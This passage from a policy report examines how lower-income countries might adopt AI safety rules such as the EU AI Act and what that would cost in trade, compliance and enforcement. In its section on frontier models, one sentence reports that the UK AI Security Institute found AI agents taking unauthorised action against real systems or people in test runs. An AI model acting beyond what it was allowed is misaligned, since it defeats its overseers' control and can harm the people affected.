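Buyers can't easily see how safe an AI system is, so they will probably pay for safety mainly when a failure would cost them money. If a bank believes that using a poorly documented supplier carries a 1 percent chance each year of a €5 million loss, it should pay up to €50,000 a year more for a supplier that removes the risk. But once the EU's high-risk duties apply, every lawful competitor will have to meet them, and competition could push this premium towards zero. Compliance would then let a company bid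 for a contract without raising the price it can charge. Economists could test this by comparing bids in European tenders before and after December 2027.

### What the older findings predict

| Older finding | Prediction for AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter pesticide limits kept small exporters out | Small suppliers of high-risk tools avoid or leave the EU market | The heaviest duties cover only some uses of AI |
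| ISO 9000 helped trade for countries with many certificates and hindered it for others | India gains from AI certificates before Malawi does | There are too few AI certificates to affect total trade yet |
| A dairy scandal hurt clean Chinese exporters | One notorious failure harms a country's other AI suppliers | A client can test software and question its maker before buying |
| Bangladeshi factories obeyed a safety law better when customers checked | A copied AI law mostly changes firms with demanding clients | An inspector can see a blocked fire exit, but bias may show up only in statistics |
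| African countries with similar data protection laws traded fewer digital services with each other | Copying the AI Act slightly reduces trade with neighbours | Data protection laws cover far more firms |
| American investors backed fewer European start-ups after the GDPR | Foreign investors hesitate over start-ups that make high-risk tools | Investors have had years of warning |
| Grey-listed countries lost capital | No comparable loss | No body lists countries for weak AI rules |

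The prediction that fixed costs will hurt small suppliers most is the best supported, because customs records, surveys and trade data all point to this pattern under older rules. The prediction about reputation is less certain because it rests on one striking scandal and on models that assume buyers cannot tell suppliers apart. The percentages from older rules should not be applied directly to AI, since they describe other products and, in many cases, richer exporters.

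### Rules for the most capable models

Laws on frontier models bind very few companies. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Schwab and colleagues found that, on published estimates, even France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold. If Kenya copied the law now, it would almost certainly not bind any Kenyan company.

Local firms would therefore pay almost nothing but gain little abroad. A Kenyan outsourcing company cannot win a German client by pointing to safety plans that an American developer has filed with the Kenyan government. The benefit would be that the government learned more about the models its citizens use, for example through reports of serious incidents.

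These rules fall mainly on American developers, so the United States might also object under a trade agreement like Malaysia's. A developer might withdraw from a small market, though that is unlikely if the government accepts documents already prepared for California or the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Anton Leicht that such countries cannot do much to constrain frontier developers and should concentrate on how people use AI. The counterargument is that training determines many of a model's dangerous abilities, and everyone who uses the model is exposed to them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

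A fixed compute threshold can also cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. An Indian or Brazilian developer might cross it, and the rules would then cost local firms money.

### Six ways to spread requirements

| Route | Who pays most of the cost | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole law | All local firms with AI systems the law covers | A regulator able to enforce all of it |
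| Exporter-only compliance | Exporters | Very little |
| Mutual recognition | Exporters, but they avoid repeat audits | Trusted accreditors and a willing partner |
| Regional testing centres | Participating governments, and firms through fees | Agreement with neighbours |
| Reliance on another regulator's assessment | Mostly foreign suppliers, who have already paid | Staff who can judge whether the assessment fits |
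| Duties scaled to firm size | Larger firms | Reliable information about firms |

Copying the whole EU AI Act gives multinationals rules they already know and gives a country's residents the same protections on paper as Europeans. Local regulators can also borrow European guidance. But firms with no European customers have to pay to comply, and the EU keeps changing the original. It postponed its duties for AI uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, so a country that had copied the old dates would now impose those duties on its own firms before the EU does.

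Copying only part of the EU's AI law can be worse than copying all of it. Okolo and Raji point out that one Nigerian bill requires risk assessment but, unlike the EU law, does not sort AI systems into risk levels. The maker of a photo-editing app might then face much the same duties as a company that scores loan applicants.

**Exporter-only compliance** needs no new law. An outsourcing company outside the EU can buy the European standard and follow it. Britain's national standards body already publishes a version that any organisation can use, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The costs fall on firms that expect to earn them back, and the studies of voluntary certificates support this route more than the others. But it does not help a Kenyan who is refused a loan by a faulty system, and small firms may never start exporting because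 they cannot afford to comply. Grants or cheap loans could help those firms.

Mutual recognition would spare exporters from paying for the same test twice. In older trade agreements it raised outsiders' exports, unless the agreement reserved the benefit for goods made in the member countries. India's accreditation board already belongs to international arrangements under which partners accept certificates from the auditors it approves, but those certificates cover standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Article 39 of the Act allows assessors in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones. That would help makers of AI for medical devices, but not companies selling hiring tools, which need no outside assessment. The poorest countries would probably wait longest for such an agreement, as they have for the EU's data adequacy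 decisions.

**Regional testing centres** spread fixed costs across countries. Suppose a centre costs $2 million a year and tests 20 systems for one country, or $100,000 per test. If ten countries shared a larger centre that cost $3 million a year and tested 200 systems, each test would cost $15,000. The World Bank recommends sharing quality infrastructure, starting with public services in important sectors and opening them to private companies later. Shared testing suits AI better than food, because a company can give a distant laboratory access to its software without shipping samples. But a credit tool that treats Kenyans fairly may treat Ghanaians unfairly, so the centre would need data from every member country. European clients would also have to trust its results.

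**Reliance on another regulator's assessment** is common for medicines, where regulators in smaller countries often use the evaluations of larger ones. It would let a country import AI medical devices without repeating European assessments, and would give foreign suppliers less reason to avoid its market. It would not work well for hiring and credit tools, because European regulators do not assess these before sale. Even a careful European test may not cover African languages or local medical conditions. Reliance also does little for exports, since it applies to imported products.

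**Duties scaled to firm size** lower the fixed cost for small firms. In the earlier example, a firm with $400,000 in domestic sales lost $13,000 a year under a law with a fixed cost of $85,000. If simpler paperwork cut that cost to $20,000, the firm would make $52,000 a year. The EU now simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for some larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But a small company can still do widespread harm, since ten people can run a system that scores a million borrowers. Lighter duties can also discourage a firm from growing past the size limit, and a foreign client may give less weight to the simpler paperwork.

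Governments can tighten AI safety rules gradually. *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards*, a CEN-CENELEC interview with the team behind the World Bank's 2025 report, gives the example of European vehicle emission limits, which moved from Euro 1 to Euro 7 over three decades, with China and India following the same path. Carmakers knew roughly what was coming. AI firms would find it harder to plan that far ahead, because AI changes much faster than engines do.

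These routes can be combined. A low-income country could leave exporters to meet European rules, rely on foreign assessments of imported medical AI, and impose simple duties on a few uses that can cause harm, such as lending. The older evidence supports this combination better than copying the whole law, which would impose costs on every covered firm while mostly benefiting exporters. Copying the law is easier to defend in a middle-income country with a working regulator and large digital sales to Europe.

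### Protecting people at home

An AI safety law can be worth passing even if it reduces a country's exports. Safety rules may prevent wrongful loan refusals, missed diagnoses and unfair dismissals, which trade statistics don't record. The World Bank recommends weighing such benefits against the costs of compliance and enforcement before making a standard compulsory, and acknowledges that this requires difficult judgements, such as what price to put on a life.

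Critics reply that unenforced rules protect nobody, and such rules can even leave a country worse off. Suppose a country has 50 careful firms, whose AI systems each cause $10,000 of harm a year, and 50 careless ones, whose systems each cause $100,000. Complying costs each firm $30,000 a year and prevents all its harm. If all 100 firms comply, the law costs $3 million and prevents $5.5 million of harm. If nobody enforces it and only the careful firms comply, it costs $1.5 million and prevents $500,000 of harm. The country loses a net $1 million a year, and the careless firms can undercut the careful ones.

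A country without an AI regulator may still be able to enforce some rules through other institutions. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Nigeria's competition and consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024 for breaking data protection rules, and that Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook moderators to sue under local labour laws. Both cases involved a rich company whose conduct had attracted a lot of attention. A small lender with a biased credit-scoring system is less likely to end up in court, so protecting its customers would depend on an authority that already inspects lenders, such as a central bank.
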